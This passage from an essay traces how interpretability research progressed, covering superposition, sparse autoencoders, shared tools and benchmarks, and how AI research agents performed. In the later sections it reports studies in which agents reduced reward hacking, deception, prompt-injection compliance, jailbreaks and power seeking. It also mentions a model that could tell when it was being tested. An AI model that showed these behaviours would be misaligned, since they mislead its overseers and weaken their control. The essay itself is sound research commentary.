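| Features present | Stored number | Recovered values | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| neither | 0 | 0 and 0 | 0 |
| first only | 1 | 1 and 0 | 0 |
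| second only | −1 | 0 and 1 | 0 |
| both | 0 | 0 and 0 | 2 |

The network recovers either feature exactly when it appears alone, but when both are present they cancel and the network loses both. If each feature is present with independent probability *p*, both are present with probability *p*², so the expected loss is 2*p*². A network that stores only the first feature has a loss of 1 whenever the second is present, so its expected loss is *p*. Sharing is better whenever *p* is below 0.5. At *p* = 0.05, the expected loss is 0.005 for sharing and 0.05 for storing one feature.

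The ReLU is essential because, without it, a stored 1 would come back as 1 on its own feature and −1 on the absent one, which is an error. The average error from sharing would then be 2*p*, always twice the error from storing only one feature. This is why older results about purely linear networks showed no sign of superposition.

The better choice also depends on the features' importance. If the second feature is only a tenth as important, sharing gives a loss of 1.1*p*² and dropping it gives a loss of 0.1*p*, so sharing is better only when *p* is below about 0.09. Elhage and colleagues mapped such boundaries both theoretically and by training models, and found that the best arrangement often changes abruptly as sparsity or importance changes.

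Tom McGrath, a researcher at DeepMind, solved a version of this case exactly, with values between 0 and 1, and found an arrangement they had missed, in which both features get a weight of 1/√2, or about 0.71. The network then reconstructs each feature as the average of the two. In the simplified version, the loss is 0 if both features or neither are present and 0.5 if only one is, so the expected loss is *p*(1 − *p*).

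| Probability of each feature | Opposite weights | One feature only | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.005 | 0.050 | 0.048 |
| 0.2 | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| 0.4 | 0.32 | 0.40 | 0.24 |
| 0.6 | 0.72 | 0.60 | 0.24 |

Opposite weights are therefore the best of the three only when *p* is below one third. This correction doesn't change the main conclusion that rare features should share space. An outsider could make the correction only because the problem was stated so exactly.

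Elhage and colleagues also showed that a network can calculate with features while they overlap. They trained networks with 40 neurons to compute the absolute values of 100 features. When features were common, each neuron handled one. As features became rarer, some neurons handled several, and eventually all of them did. Real networks also contain both single-feature neurons and polysemantic ones, which respond to several features. In InceptionV1, as the toy model would predict, polysemantic neurons are more common in later layers, which respond to rarer things.

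Others could easily check this work. People at OpenAI, DeepMind and the nonprofit Redwood Research worked from a draft, wrote their own code and reproduced parts of the results. The two from OpenAI said they had done it "with very little fuss".

### From the statement to sparse autoencoders

Elhage and colleagues proposed three ways to deal with superposition: train networks that don't have it, find the overlapping directions after training, or combine the two. They described finding the directions as a fairly standard sparse coding problem, though a huge one for a large model, so anyone who knew sparse coding could start on it immediately.

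Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge, at the company Conjecture, did so before the end of 2022. They used a sparse autoencoder, a small network that turns a list of neuron outputs into a longer list of feature strengths and rebuilds the outputs from those strengths. A penalty on the total strength makes the autoencoder use few features for each input.

In the two-feature example, suppose the stored number is 0.8. An autoencoder that has learned the directions +1 and −1 could represent it as 0.8 of the first feature alone, or as 1.8 of the first and 1.0 of the second, since 1.8 − 1.0 is also 0.8. The total strength is 0.8 in the simple representation and 2.8 in the other, so the penalty makes training favor the simple one. The simple representation is usually correct if features are rare.

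Sharkey and his colleagues tested the method on artificial data, where they knew the features, and recovered them almost perfectly. Their first attempt on a small language model was inconclusive, possibly because the autoencoders were too small or needed more training.

Two groups then succeeded within three weeks of each other. On September 15, 2023, Hoagy Cunningham and colleagues released *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, which builds on the Conjecture trial. One of the interim reports they had posted on an online forum, *Autointerpretation finds sparse coding beats alternatives*, compared the features with individual neurons, random directions and two older statistical methods. A language model wrote an explanation of each candidate feature, and the feature's score measured how well that explanation predicted when the feature was active.

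On October 4, 2023, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues published Anthropic's version, *Towards Monosemanticity*. They studied a one-layer language model with 512 neurons, one of which responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. They trained autoencoders on 8 billion samples of the neurons' activity and focused on 4,096 features, many of which had a clear meaning, such as text in Arabic script. They also tried stronger sparse coding methods, but worried that these might find features the language model couldn't use.

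They also compared two language models that differed only in their random starting points and the order of their training data. A typical feature in one model had a correlation of 0.72 with the most similar feature in the other, compared with 0.46 for neurons. So the features are more reproducible than the neurons, although comparing two nearly identical models is the easiest test of this.

### How replaceable the solution was

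The two papers appeared 19 days apart, so if one group had not existed, the field would still have had interpretable features from a language model at almost the same time. Few of the multiple discoveries in Merton's essays are so close together. Beyond this shared result, each paper's value came from its quality, and Anthropic's was unusually thorough.

But the groups were not independent, since both started from *Toy Models of Superposition* and knew of the Conjecture trial. In May 2023, Bricken, Batson and colleagues announced that Anthropic was now concentrating on finding directions after training, and mentioned that Sharkey's group had investigated the approach and been in touch with them. In the October paper, Bricken and colleagues credited Sharkey's group with focusing on sparse autoencoders while Anthropic was still exploring several approaches. Without that trial, the solution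 might have taken some months longer.

These dates give a rough comparison between stating the problem and solving it:

| Step | Date | Time since the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| Olah and colleagues name superposition | March 2020 | |
| Elhage and colleagues state it exactly | September 2022 | 30 months |
| Cunningham and colleagues extract features from language models | September 2023 | 12 months |
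| Bricken and colleagues do the same | October 2023 | 19 days |

This example is limited evidence that stating a problem exactly leads to a quick solution. The solution came quickly partly because the technique already existed and the statement named it. Other exact statements, like that of the shutdown problem, didn't point to a standard technique, and those problems still lack an agreed solution. More people were also working on interpretability in 2023 than in 2020, which shortens any delay.

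Stating the problem precisely may not have been necessary for building the tools. By 2021 another group had applied sparse coding to a 12-layer language model, and researchers had used a sparse autoencoder on word vectors before that. According to Bricken and colleagues, however, the 2021 group looked for fewer directions than the model had dimensions. The toy model gave people who believe in superposition a reason to look for more. Without it, someone would probably have tried more directions eventually, if only to see whether the results improved.

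No one is known to have developed the toy model independently. Redwood's researchers published a slightly different one, but Anthropic's work had inspired it. The mathematics was old and the experiments were tiny, so someone could have done this in 2016, when Goh asked his question. Nobody did, and the idea eventually came from Olah, who had been studying polysemantic neurons for at least five years. But the people who quickly reproduced the results in 2022 were clearly interested in the subject and capable of writing something similar. It seems reasonable to guess that without Anthropic's work the toy model would have arrived one or two years later, compared with weeks or months for the solution.

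### Where the toy model may be wrong

Anthropic's own follow-up work exposed the first serious flaw. Elhage and colleagues had expected each neuron in a network without superposition to have one meaning, and thought such a network would be valuable for research even if it performed badly. Anthropic spent a good deal of time trying to build one. Brian Chen produced networks in which neurons typically fired one at a time, which rules out overlap, but the neurons were still polysemantic.

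Bricken and colleagues explain this with a single neuron that either fires or stays silent. Suppose there are four equally common situations, A, B, C and D, each followed by a different word. If the neuron fires only in A, the network predicts the next word perfectly a quarter of the time and otherwise has to guess among three. If it fires in both A and B, the network always has to guess between two. Language models train on cross-entropy, a loss based on the logarithm of the probability given to the right word, so the averages are:

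fires in A only: ¾ × ln 3 ≈ 0.82

fires in A and B: ln 2 ≈ 0.69

The network does better with a neuron that has two meanings, even though nothing overlaps. The toy model did not show this because it used squared error, under which the two arrangements can be equally good. The problem does not affect sparse autoencoders, which also use squared error, but it ruled out one of the three proposed solutions for language models. This is a clear case of the risk in Wehling's account of selective specification, because a convenient choice in an exact statement led capable people to work in an unproductive direction for months.

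The toy models may also be wrong about how features are arranged. In the simplest ones, features push each other apart and end up evenly spaced. Bricken and colleagues found that related features clump together, and concluded that their earlier picture had been missing something crucial. One reason for the clumping is that features with similar effects get similar directions. For example, a feature for digits in base64, a way of writing data as text, predicts almost the same next characters as a feature for letters in base64.

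Some features may need more than one direction to represent. A network could represent the days of the week as seven points in order around a circle. In 2024 Joshua Engels and colleagues found circles like this for days and months in several language models. A circle needs two dimensions, and neither is meaningful by itself. A sparse autoencoder would have to cover the circle with separate directions, perhaps one for each day, which wouldn't show that Tuesday lies between Monday and Wednesday.

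This might also explain why larger autoencoders keep splitting features into narrower ones. Bricken and colleagues found hundreds of features for the word "the" in different contexts, such as physics and mathematics. If the underlying object is a continuous surface, the number of features depends on how finely the autoencoder divides it, and there may be no correct number.

The best reply to these doubts comes from a network trained to predict moves in Othello. Researchers could recover the board position from its internal activity, but only with a nonlinear method, which suggested that the network didn't store the position as directions. Olah predicted that it did, but with different features. Neel Nanda, then an independent researcher, reached the same conclusion and confirmed it. The network had learned "my piece" and "my opponent's piece" instead of "black" and "white", because it predicts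 moves for both players. A linear method worked once the pieces were labeled as "mine" and "my opponent's", and Nanda could change the moves the network predicted by editing the directions.

The prediction could have failed, so its success is evidence that directions matter. But it also shows how flexible the hypothesis is, because a supporter can always answer a failed search for directions by saying that the researchers looked for the wrong features. The toy model sets no limit on how many alternatives they should try. Elhage and colleagues also had no firm definition of a feature. Their working definition, which they admitted was slightly circular, was a property that a sufficiently large network would reliably represent with a dedicated neuron.

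Clumps and circles are compatible with superposition in the broad sense, since several of them can overlap in the same space just as single directions can. Bricken and colleagues said their experiments made them more confident in some version of the hypothesis, though they were less sure which one. Part of their reason was that so many features were interpretable and had sensible effects on the model's predictions. A later update on the Transformer Circuits Thread left open whether models are really made of a definite set of features or features are just a useful way to describe models.

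Elhage and colleagues expected superposition to carry over from the toy model to large networks, but were much less certain about pentagons and other geometric patterns. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) gives some evidence that superposition does carry over. It uses a version of the toy model with 1,000 features to help explain why language models improve so predictably as they get larger. Random directions in a space of *m* dimensions have an average squared overlap of 1/*m*, so doubling the width of a network that represents more features than it has dimensions halves the interference. The paper finds that open language models roughly follow this pattern.

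The same paper shows that the amount of superposition in the toy networks depends strongly on weight decay, a common training setting that shrinks weights, so sparsity and importance alone don't determine it. A match with the overall error is also weak evidence about the individual features, because almost any crowded set of directions would produce a similar curve.

Whether a model has a definite set of features matters a great deal for safety. Elhage and colleagues wanted a complete list of a model's features because it would help them show that the model will never do certain things, such as deliberately deceive people. If there is no definite set, nobody can complete the list. An incomplete list can't show that a model has no other way to deceive, but it could still help people find particular features and change the model's behavior. Researchers later tested these uses with shared dictionaries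 and benchmarks.

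## Interpretability: shared libraries, trained dictionaries and benchmarks

In 2022, anyone looking for overlapping features in a real language model had to read the numbers inside the model while it ran and change some of them to see what happened. One person could write the code for this. The search also required training a sparse autoencoder, whose list of learned directions researchers call a dictionary. Training dictionaries for a whole model took far more computing than most people outside large companies could afford.

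### Reading and editing a model

*Garcon* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes an internal Anthropic tool for reading and changing activations, the numbers a model computes as it runs. A researcher could attach a short function to any named point in a model and use it to save the activations there or replace them, for example by setting a neuron to zero. The tool also worked on models too large for one computer. It had about 1,000 lines of code, but these relied heavily on Anthropic's other software. Anthropic didn't release the tool, but it invited other laboratories to get in touch if they wanted to build one.

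Neel Nanda, one of Garcon's co-authors, then left Anthropic to do independent research. In 2022 he wrote TransformerLens, modeling its core features on Garcon. In his introduction to the library, *Transformer Lens*, he writes that he "got extremely frustrated by the state of open source tooling".

A single edit to a model is easy even without a shared library. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which raising the activations of three neurons in Llama 3.1 8B makes the model continue "The truth is the" with a word like "lie" instead of "truth". The edit takes six lines in PyTorch, the standard software for neural networks, and three in the paper's own library, NNsight. A shared library helps more when a researcher makes hundreds of edits, or wants to repeat an experiment on a model whose parts are arranged differently.

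TransformerLens handled those differences by rewriting every supported model in one common form. The same experiment then worked on all of them, but somebody had to rewrite each new kind of model by hand, and the library fell behind. In 2025 its maintainer, Bryce Meyer, asked on the funding site Manifund for $10,000 to cover two months of work, or $30,000 in total to cover the rest of the year. One supporter noted that more than 500 public code repositories depended on the library, including some from Meta and Redwood Research. Callum McDougall, who used TransformerLens to create a training course, called keeping such a library running "a neglected and difficult task".

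Meyer did get funding, but later had to step back. Jonah Larson, a software engineer he had worked with, took over in February 2026. In *TransformerLens 3.0*, Larson (2026) announced a version that wraps the original models instead of rewriting them. It supports about 9,000 models, up from about 200 in the previous version.

### Models too large for a university

Researchers need hardware that can run a model before interpretability software is any use to them. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues, most of them at Northeastern University, note that a model with 530 billion parameters takes up a terabyte of GPU memory. They also looked at 184 interpretability papers. Of those published since February 2023, 60.6 percent studied only models that score below 40 percent on MMLU, where guessing scores 25 percent. Better open models existed by then, so the researchers who studied only weaker ones probably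 lacked the equipment or engineering skill to use them.

Their solution combines NNsight, which records an experiment as a graph of operations and the points where they connect to the model, with the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a computing service that keeps large models loaded. NNsight can send the graph to NDIF, which inserts the operations into the model and returns only the results the user asked for. This lets many people safely share one copy of a model. Several people could also share a Garcon server, but it ran any code they sent, which would be unsafe in a public service. In tests, using NDIF was faster than loading and running the model oneself for models with about 3 billion parameters or more.

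The US National Science Foundation funded NDIF with a $9 million grant, according to Northeastern University's *National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) to advance the science of AI*. Northeastern announced the project in May 2024 in *NSF funds groundbreaking research project led by Northeastern to 'democratize' artificial intelligence* (2024). The money arrives in installments over four years, and HigherGov's *National Deep Inference Fabric for Large AI Systems* lists $6.2 million committed so far. NDIF's main computer, DeltaAI, is also publicly funded. But NDIF can't give anyone access to the internals of closed models like Claude unless their developers agree to install it.

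### Trained dictionaries

In August 2024 Google DeepMind released dictionaries for its open Gemma 2 models. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) explains that most earlier dictionaries for modern models covered a single layer, and that companies had trained some of the best on models nobody else could inspect. A researcher needs dictionaries for every layer to follow a computation from input to output.

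Training one dictionary takes fairly little computing. The team processed 4,096 tokens every 45 milliseconds when training a dictionary of about 131,000 features on eight of Google's older chips. At that speed, 8 billion tokens take about 24 hours. A university group could manage this, but the main release has more than 400 dictionaries, or over 2,000 counting versions that use more or fewer features at a time. Training them took more than a fifth of the computing used to train GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model.

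Storage was an even bigger obstacle. At a typical point in the 9-billion-parameter model, each token produces 3,584 numbers of four bytes each, so 8 billion tokens fill about 115 terabytes. The team saved activations at three points in each of the model's 42 layers and each of a smaller model's 26 layers, for a total of about 20 pebibytes (22,500 terabytes). At a cloud price of $20 per terabyte per month, storing the data would cost an outsider about $450,000 a month, but users of the finished dictionaries don't need it.

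A successor, Gemma Scope 2, followed in 2025. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) describes it as covering every Gemma 3 model from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. It also adds many transcoders. A transcoder is similar to a sparse autoencoder, but it predicts the output of part of a network from its input, so researchers can use it to see how some features produce others.

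Each feature in a dictionary is a list of numbers, and researchers look at the text that activates it to work out what it represents. Johnny Lin, a former Apple engineer, built the website Neuronpedia for this in 2023, at first as a game in which players explained neurons. He started with a three-month grant and, by his own account, paid some of the bills himself. In early 2024 he dropped the game and turned the site into a service for researchers, with a year of support from the Long-Term Future Fund. Later funders include Open Philanthropy and Anthropic. *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source* (Lin, 2025) announced the release of the code and more than 4 terabytes of data, covering over 60 million features and other concepts from 11 models.

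In May 2025 two participants in Anthropic's fellowship program, Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski, released a library for tracing how features affect one another, using a method Anthropic had published two months earlier. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) write in *circuit-tracer* that people had plenty of software for training dictionaries but very little for finding the features that matter for an answer, displaying the connections between them, and editing features to check the explanation. Their library does all three on models with up to 14 billion parameters, whereas earlier open-source work had stopped at 2 billion.

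An attribution graph of a small Gemma model shows how it completes "The state containing Dallas has its capital in". The model first activates features for Texas and then features for saying "Austin", though it also uses shortcuts straight from Dallas to Austin. People had made more than 7,000 such graphs on Neuronpedia by August 2025, according to Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, a group from five organizations.

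They also describe some failures. Other researchers had evidence that language models represent numbers along a helix and add them using something like trigonometry. The graphs instead showed a lookup table of features for particular combinations of numbers. This is the same weakness as with the circle of weekdays.

The library needed only a few people, but it depended on other people's infrastructure. It used TransformerLens to run the models, Gemma Scope for the first transcoders, and Neuronpedia to reach people who don't program.

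### Three benchmarks

When Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope, researchers still didn't agree on how to judge a dictionary. They usually measured how accurately the dictionary rebuilt the activations and how few features it needed, but a dictionary can do well on both and still be useless. Three benchmarks appeared in the first four months of 2025.

*AxBench* (2025) tests steering, which means changing a model's activations to push its answers toward a concept. A language model gives each answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the user's instruction and reading fluently. The score is the harmonic mean of the three, so an answer that ignores the instruction scores 0 however well it covers the concept. Asking the model to mention the concept scored about 0.9 on average, while steering with features from Gemma Scope's sparse autoencoders scored less than 0.2.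 Sparse autoencoders also did worse than simple methods at detecting concepts in text.

*SAEBench* (2025) compares autoencoders using eight kinds of measurement. One is for feature absorption, where a feature that seems to mean "starts with S" doesn't activate on the word "short" because a feature for that word activates instead. Anyone relying on the first feature would miss such cases without knowing it. *SAEBench* scored more than 200 autoencoders and found that better results on the usual measures often didn't lead to better results on practical tasks.

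The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and Wiegreffe, 2025), covers a wider range of methods. It sets four tasks for five models. One half tests whether methods can find which parts of a model matter for a task. The other half tests whether they can find where the model stores an intermediate result, such as the carried digit in an addition. The sum 21 + 35 has no carry and gives 56. If a method has found where the carry is stored, copying the carry from a problem that has one into this one should change the answer to 66.

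The best method for this used examples labeled with the correct intermediate result. Features from sparse autoencoders were no better than ordinary neurons. Other researchers then used the benchmark in a shared competition, and *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that entries using nonlinear methods were substantially better at locating intermediate results.

None of these tests can show whether a dictionary contains a model's true features, because nobody knows what those are. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) used artificial data with known features, as the Conjecture researchers had in 2022. Its autoencoders recovered only 9 percent of the features, whereas those in the 2022 trial recovered almost all of them. Results on artificial data therefore depend heavily on how the data is made.

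### Google DeepMind changes course

In early 2024 the Google DeepMind interpretability team's two main goals were to scale sparse autoencoders to larger models and to study how they work. A year later, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on the same team reported trying to use the autoencoders for a practical task, detecting harmful intent in users' prompts, including kinds of prompts that were not in the detector's training data.

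They compared detectors built from a few autoencoder features with linear probes, which work directly on the activations. The probes were nearly perfect even on unfamiliar prompts. The detectors could fit the training examples but were clearly worse on unfamiliar ones. The team decided to lower the priority of sparse autoencoder research. Nanda, who by then led the team, later said that this experiment was one of several failures behind the decision.

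*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* reached a similar result on a wider range of datasets. Autoencoders sometimes performed best on a single dataset, but no combination of methods that included them consistently beat combinations of simple methods alone. Nanda and Senthooran Rajamanoharan worked on both projects, so the second result is not fully independent of the first.

Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in late 2025, describes the team's move away from trying to reverse-engineer models completely. The team now chooses problems that matter for the safety of advanced AI and measures progress on tasks that stand in for those problems. It advises researchers to start with the simplest methods, such as prompting a model or reading its written reasoning, and to try more complicated ones only when these fail. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda,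 2025) cites Anthropic's work on a model that could tell when people were testing it, in which simple steering worked better than more complex methods.

One commenter objected that nobody can predict how the most important breakthroughs will be useful. Newton and Darwin couldn't have said in advance what their theories would be good for. This is a fair point about science in general, but it doesn't give much reason to keep working on a particular method after simpler ones have repeatedly outperformed it.

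### Whether the tools favored one method

There is a good case that shared tools drew too many people to sparse autoencoders. TransformerLens and NNsight work equally well with any method, but a free set of dictionaries makes one method much easier to use. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* observes that sparse autoencoders had been the hot topic for a year and a half, yet few people had carefully compared them with standard alternatives. Anyone with one decent dictionary could have run a small version of that comparison in late 2023, without Gemma Scope and before others put so many resources into building hundreds of dictionaries, because a linear probe takes very little compute to train.

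One can also argue that the tools exposed the weakness sooner. Before Gemma Scope was released in August 2024, an outsider whose autoencoder did badly couldn't tell whether the method or the training was at fault. The Conjecture researchers had this problem in 2022. Gemma Scope let anyone test dictionaries that a leading laboratory had trained with great care. AxBench did so within five months. Two months after that, Google DeepMind published its own negative result, making it one of the first to report evidence against a method it had put a great deal into.

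The dates support the second case better. Several discouraging results appeared between January and April 2025, soon after good dictionaries became free, and critics would have found it much harder to persuade anyone using dictionaries they had trained themselves. But the first case is right that a cheap comparison should have come before the expensive training.

The tests may also be unfair to sparse autoencoders, because most of the benchmark tasks specify the concept in advance, where simple methods are strongest. A probe needs labeled examples, so it works only when a researcher already knows what to look for. Lindsey and colleagues value autoencoders mainly for suggesting hypotheses nobody had thought of, which researchers can then test by other means. Another researcher similarly complained that he saw no strong reason to expect interpretability to help with the harmful-intent task.

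The argument continued in 2026. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) went back to AxBench and Gemma 2 and found that sparse autoencoders can beat simple baselines at steering after all. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) questioned the benchmarks themselves. Shared models, dictionaries and scoring rules make such disagreements much easier to settle, because each side can rerun the other's experiments.

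### How soon others would have built the same tools

For most of these tools, somebody else built something similar at nearly the same time.

| Tool | First available | Similar work by others | Likely delay without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| TransformerLens | 2022 | baukit, 2022; pyvene and Penzai, 2024 | some months |
| Neuronpedia | 2023 | earlier, smaller neuron browsers by Nanda and OpenAI | about a year |
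| NDIF | 2024 | Petals, which shares models across volunteers' computers, 2023 | several years |
| Gemma Scope | August 2024 | Llama Scope, October 2024 | a few months |
| circuit-tracer | May 2025 | libraries by EleutherAI and Goodfire, by August 2025 | at most three months |
| Benchmarks | January to April 2025 | one another | some months |

The delays are guesses, but some have strong evidence behind them. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues timed a standard edit on Llama 3.1 8B with four libraries, including TransformerLens and baukit. They found that all four took about a third of a second, and recommend choosing between them by convenience. Without Nanda's TransformerLens, newcomers would probably have had a harder time for a year or two, because baukit was less complete rather than because a library would have arrived later.

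The rival tracing libraries were less independent than one would think from their dates. EleutherAI and Goodfire wrote their own code, but both were implementing Anthropic's published method, and Anthropic spent considerable time helping other organizations use it. None of the three libraries would have existed in that form without the method. Given the method, Hanna and Piotrowski's work made a public version available weeks or months sooner.

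Gemma Scope shows that a large computing bill doesn't always mean a long delay before others release something similar. Only two months later, OpenMOSS, a research group at Fudan University in Shanghai, released 256 dictionaries covering every layer of Llama 3.1 8B. This set was smaller and covered only one model, but it was good enough for much of the same research. Several organizations could afford such a project in 2024, and the popularity of sparse autoencoders gave them a reason to pay for it.

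NDIF is harder to replace. Petals can also run large models for people who can't host them, but it sends a model's internal state to the user and back for every edit, which made it much slower than NDIF in a direct comparison. Companies have little commercial reason to let outsiders edit the internals of the largest models, and universities can rarely afford to provide that access. The most likely substitute was another government grant, though it's unclear when one would have come.

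Upkeep may also be hard to replace. Nanda could write the first version of TransformerLens without anyone's permission, but a few years later the library depended on one maintainer who was looking for $10,000, and then on whether that maintainer knew someone willing to take over. AI may be making this work easier, since Larson is building a tool that uses Claude to draft support for each new model. Lin, Chanin and Hanna (2026) say in *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* that building an interpretability tool now often takes only a few dollars and a good prompt.

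## What AI research systems can supply

By 2026, the "others" who might make a contribution included AI systems. Agents that cost a few dollars an hour could read the literature, run experiments and write software without a break. For some contributions, they could shorten the time until someone else would have made them from months to days. But an agent starts work only when somebody gives it a task, so the delay also depends on how soon someone thinks to assign it.

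### Solving problems that people have stated

Agents do best on problems that come with a score. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked AI agents to fix ten well-known failures of language models, each measured by three to five benchmarks. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and worked in teams of five. Each agent read a survey of earlier research, proposed a training method, and trained a small open model with it for about half an hour on one GPU. A separate program scored the result. The agents shared their scores and code and tried again, for up to 48 hours.

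The score for each benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

(score after training − score before) / (perfect score − score before)

A model that went from 0.4 to 0.7 would have closed half the gap to 1.0. The overall score was the geometric mean across benchmarks, so a method that closed 90 percent of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third scored zero. The evaluation also rejected any method that clearly made the model worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

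| Failure | What the model does wrong | Gap closed by the best method |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | exploits a stand-in for the real goal | 96% |
| Deception | says things it knows to be false when under pressure | 82% |
| Prompt injection | follows instructions hidden in the data it is processing | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | complies with a harmful request in disguise | 67% |
| Social bias | lets a person's demographic group affect what it writes | 60% |
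| Privacy violation | reveals or uses personal information where it shouldn't | 57% |
| Power seeking | takes harmful or covert actions to gain an advantage | 41% |
| Hallucination | makes claims that its source doesn't support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | answers confidently when it doesn't know | 39% |
| Sycophancy | abandons the truth to agree with the user | 26% |

In all ten cases the best method also improved results on a benchmark the agents never saw, and it still worked on larger models.

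For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety contributed 30 ideas for seven of the failures. Each had up to eight hours to develop an idea. The best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. On jailbreaks, the best AI method closed 67 percent of the gap and the best human idea closed 10 percent. On sycophancy, the figures were 26 percent and 12 percent.

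The contest was uneven, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing a result, while the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts, some of which will have scored well by luck. The difference looks even larger in Anthropic's summary, where AI closed 85 percent of the deception gap and people closed 20 percent. The summary seems to compare the agents' best methods with the average human idea, but the best human idea closed at least half of the gap.

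The price matters more than the exact margin. An agent costs about $4 an hour, so a team of five working for 48 hours costs about $960, excluding GPUs. The researchers earned $150 an hour, or $1,200 for a full eight hours.

Starting from a researcher's idea didn't help the agents either. They did about as well in 30 runs that began that way as in 30 runs where they chose their own direction. But they drew heavily on published research. On sycophancy, 98 percent of their methods followed an approach from one earlier paper.

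People had also chosen the ten failures, collected and validated the benchmarks, and kept one back as a test. The variety of benchmarks mattered, because agents that worked on only one didn't find a method that generalized. Chen and colleagues write that without benchmarks the agents would "have nothing to hill-climb against". They expect humans to keep choosing or building the measures, and they point out that success is much harder to measure for scalable oversight and eliciting latent knowledge than for these ten failures.

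An earlier project was more closely related to oversight. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues asked agents to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. In one set of experiments, the agents recovered 97 percent of the performance lost by not having correct labels. According to Anthropic, this took 800 hours of agents' work and cost about $18,000. Researchers at OpenAI had posed the problem and defined the measure in 2023.

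Some mathematical problems are exact enough that nobody needs to build a benchmark for them. In 3-SAT, for example, the task is to decide whether some choice of true or false for *n* variables satisfies a list of conditions, each involving at most three of the variables. Trying every choice takes 2ⁿ attempts. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi conjectured that any method needs time that grows exponentially with *n*, a claim now called the Exponential Time Hypothesis. An algorithm that solves 3-SAT in time 2 to the power √*n*, for instance, would refute it.

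In October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each released an AI-discovered result that would refute the hypothesis if correct. Guan and colleagues cite both results and note that they are still under review. If they hold up, they will look like one of Merton's multiple discoveries, although the second may have drawn on the first. Another case, from earlier in 2026, is further along. OpenAI announced that one of its models had disproved a central conjecture in discrete geometry, the study of arrangements of points and shapes. When a problem is this exact and this well known, more than one researcher could probably solve it.

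### Building tools

*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes in unusual detail how far the cost of building software has fallen. Bun is a widely used program for running JavaScript. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wanted to move Bun's 535,496 lines of code from the programming language Zig to Rust because Rust's compiler rejects many of the memory errors that had been causing crashes.

He first spent about three hours with Claude working out how to translate common patterns, and had it write them up as a guide. After a trial on three files, he set agents to work on all 1,448. Within two minutes they were undoing one another's changes, so he had to restrict which commands they could use. At the peak, about 64 agents ran at once. Each change went to two reviewers, which saw only the new code and were told to assume it was wrong. Two days after the first full test run, the number of test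 files with failures had fallen from 972 to 23.

The job took 11 days and about $165,000 of computing. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year. By that estimate, the agents were more than thirty times as fast, and if each engineer cost $250,000, they did the work for less than a quarter of the price. The team fixed all 19 known regressions in the new version. The programmer Simon Willison noted that Anthropic's own programming tool, Claude Code, has used it since June. Sumner works at Anthropic and used a model that it had not yet released, so other people could not have done the same then, though they probably could within months.

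He also says that without AI, the team would never have spent a year on a rewrite and would have kept fixing the bugs one at a time. Similarly, some tools that AI safety researchers need may never be built without AI, because nobody can justify spending a year of an engineer's time on them.

The rewrite shows much less about choosing what to build. Sumner identified the problem, considered stricter coding rules and another language, and decided to translate everything literally, all at once. He watched the agents for most of the 11 days. The old program also specified almost exactly what the new one should do, and the agents could find their mistakes by running an existing test suite with more than a million checks. The first version of a research tool has no such specification or test suite. Whoever designed the first off-switch task had to decide to give the agent a hidden performance score,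 and no test would have failed if they had left it out.

AI's ability to write code also does little for infrastructure that isn't software. Much of GPQA's value for oversight came from people who spent half an hour on a question and still got it wrong. NDIF needs a large publicly funded computer. AI probably shortens the delay most for libraries like TransformerLens and circuit-tracer, where the likely delay was already short.

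### Choosing experiments and judging proposals

AI systems need something like a researcher's judgment to decide what to study as well as how to study it. Recent tests of their judgment have produced sharply conflicting results.

Models seem to choose experiments fairly well. Chen and colleagues had agents work on the ten alignment failures. The agents did not need a researcher to pick their direction, and they changed their approach based on the results. On jailbreaks and concealed uncertainty, they switched from imitating good answers to learning from comparisons between answers once the comparisons method scored better.

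The blog post *Taste Is the Next Capability AI Will Crack* describes how Anthropic compared models with researchers in real research sessions. Opus 4.7's suggestion for the next step beat the researcher's in 50 percent of cases, and a Claude Mythos model's did in 60 percent.

In *TASTE* (August 2026), Baig, Joren and Benton tested a different part of the job, judging which research proposals are better. They had a model write 135 AI safety proposals and asked ten safety researchers to score them, discuss their disagreements in pairs and score them again. They then used the scores to select 92 pairs of proposals in which one researcher was strongly confident that one proposal was clearly better. Other researchers' scores agreed with that preference an estimated 77 percent of the time. The best model, Fable 5, agreed 60 percent of the time, and the other models did no better than chance.

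With 92 pairs, random guessing would usually score between about 40 and 60 percent, so even Fable 5's result is barely distinguishable from guessing. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,099 machine-learning proposals for models to judge, which would narrow that range to about three points either side of 50 percent. But its labels record whether reviewers thought the methods were sound, and a sound proposal can still address a problem that hardly matters.

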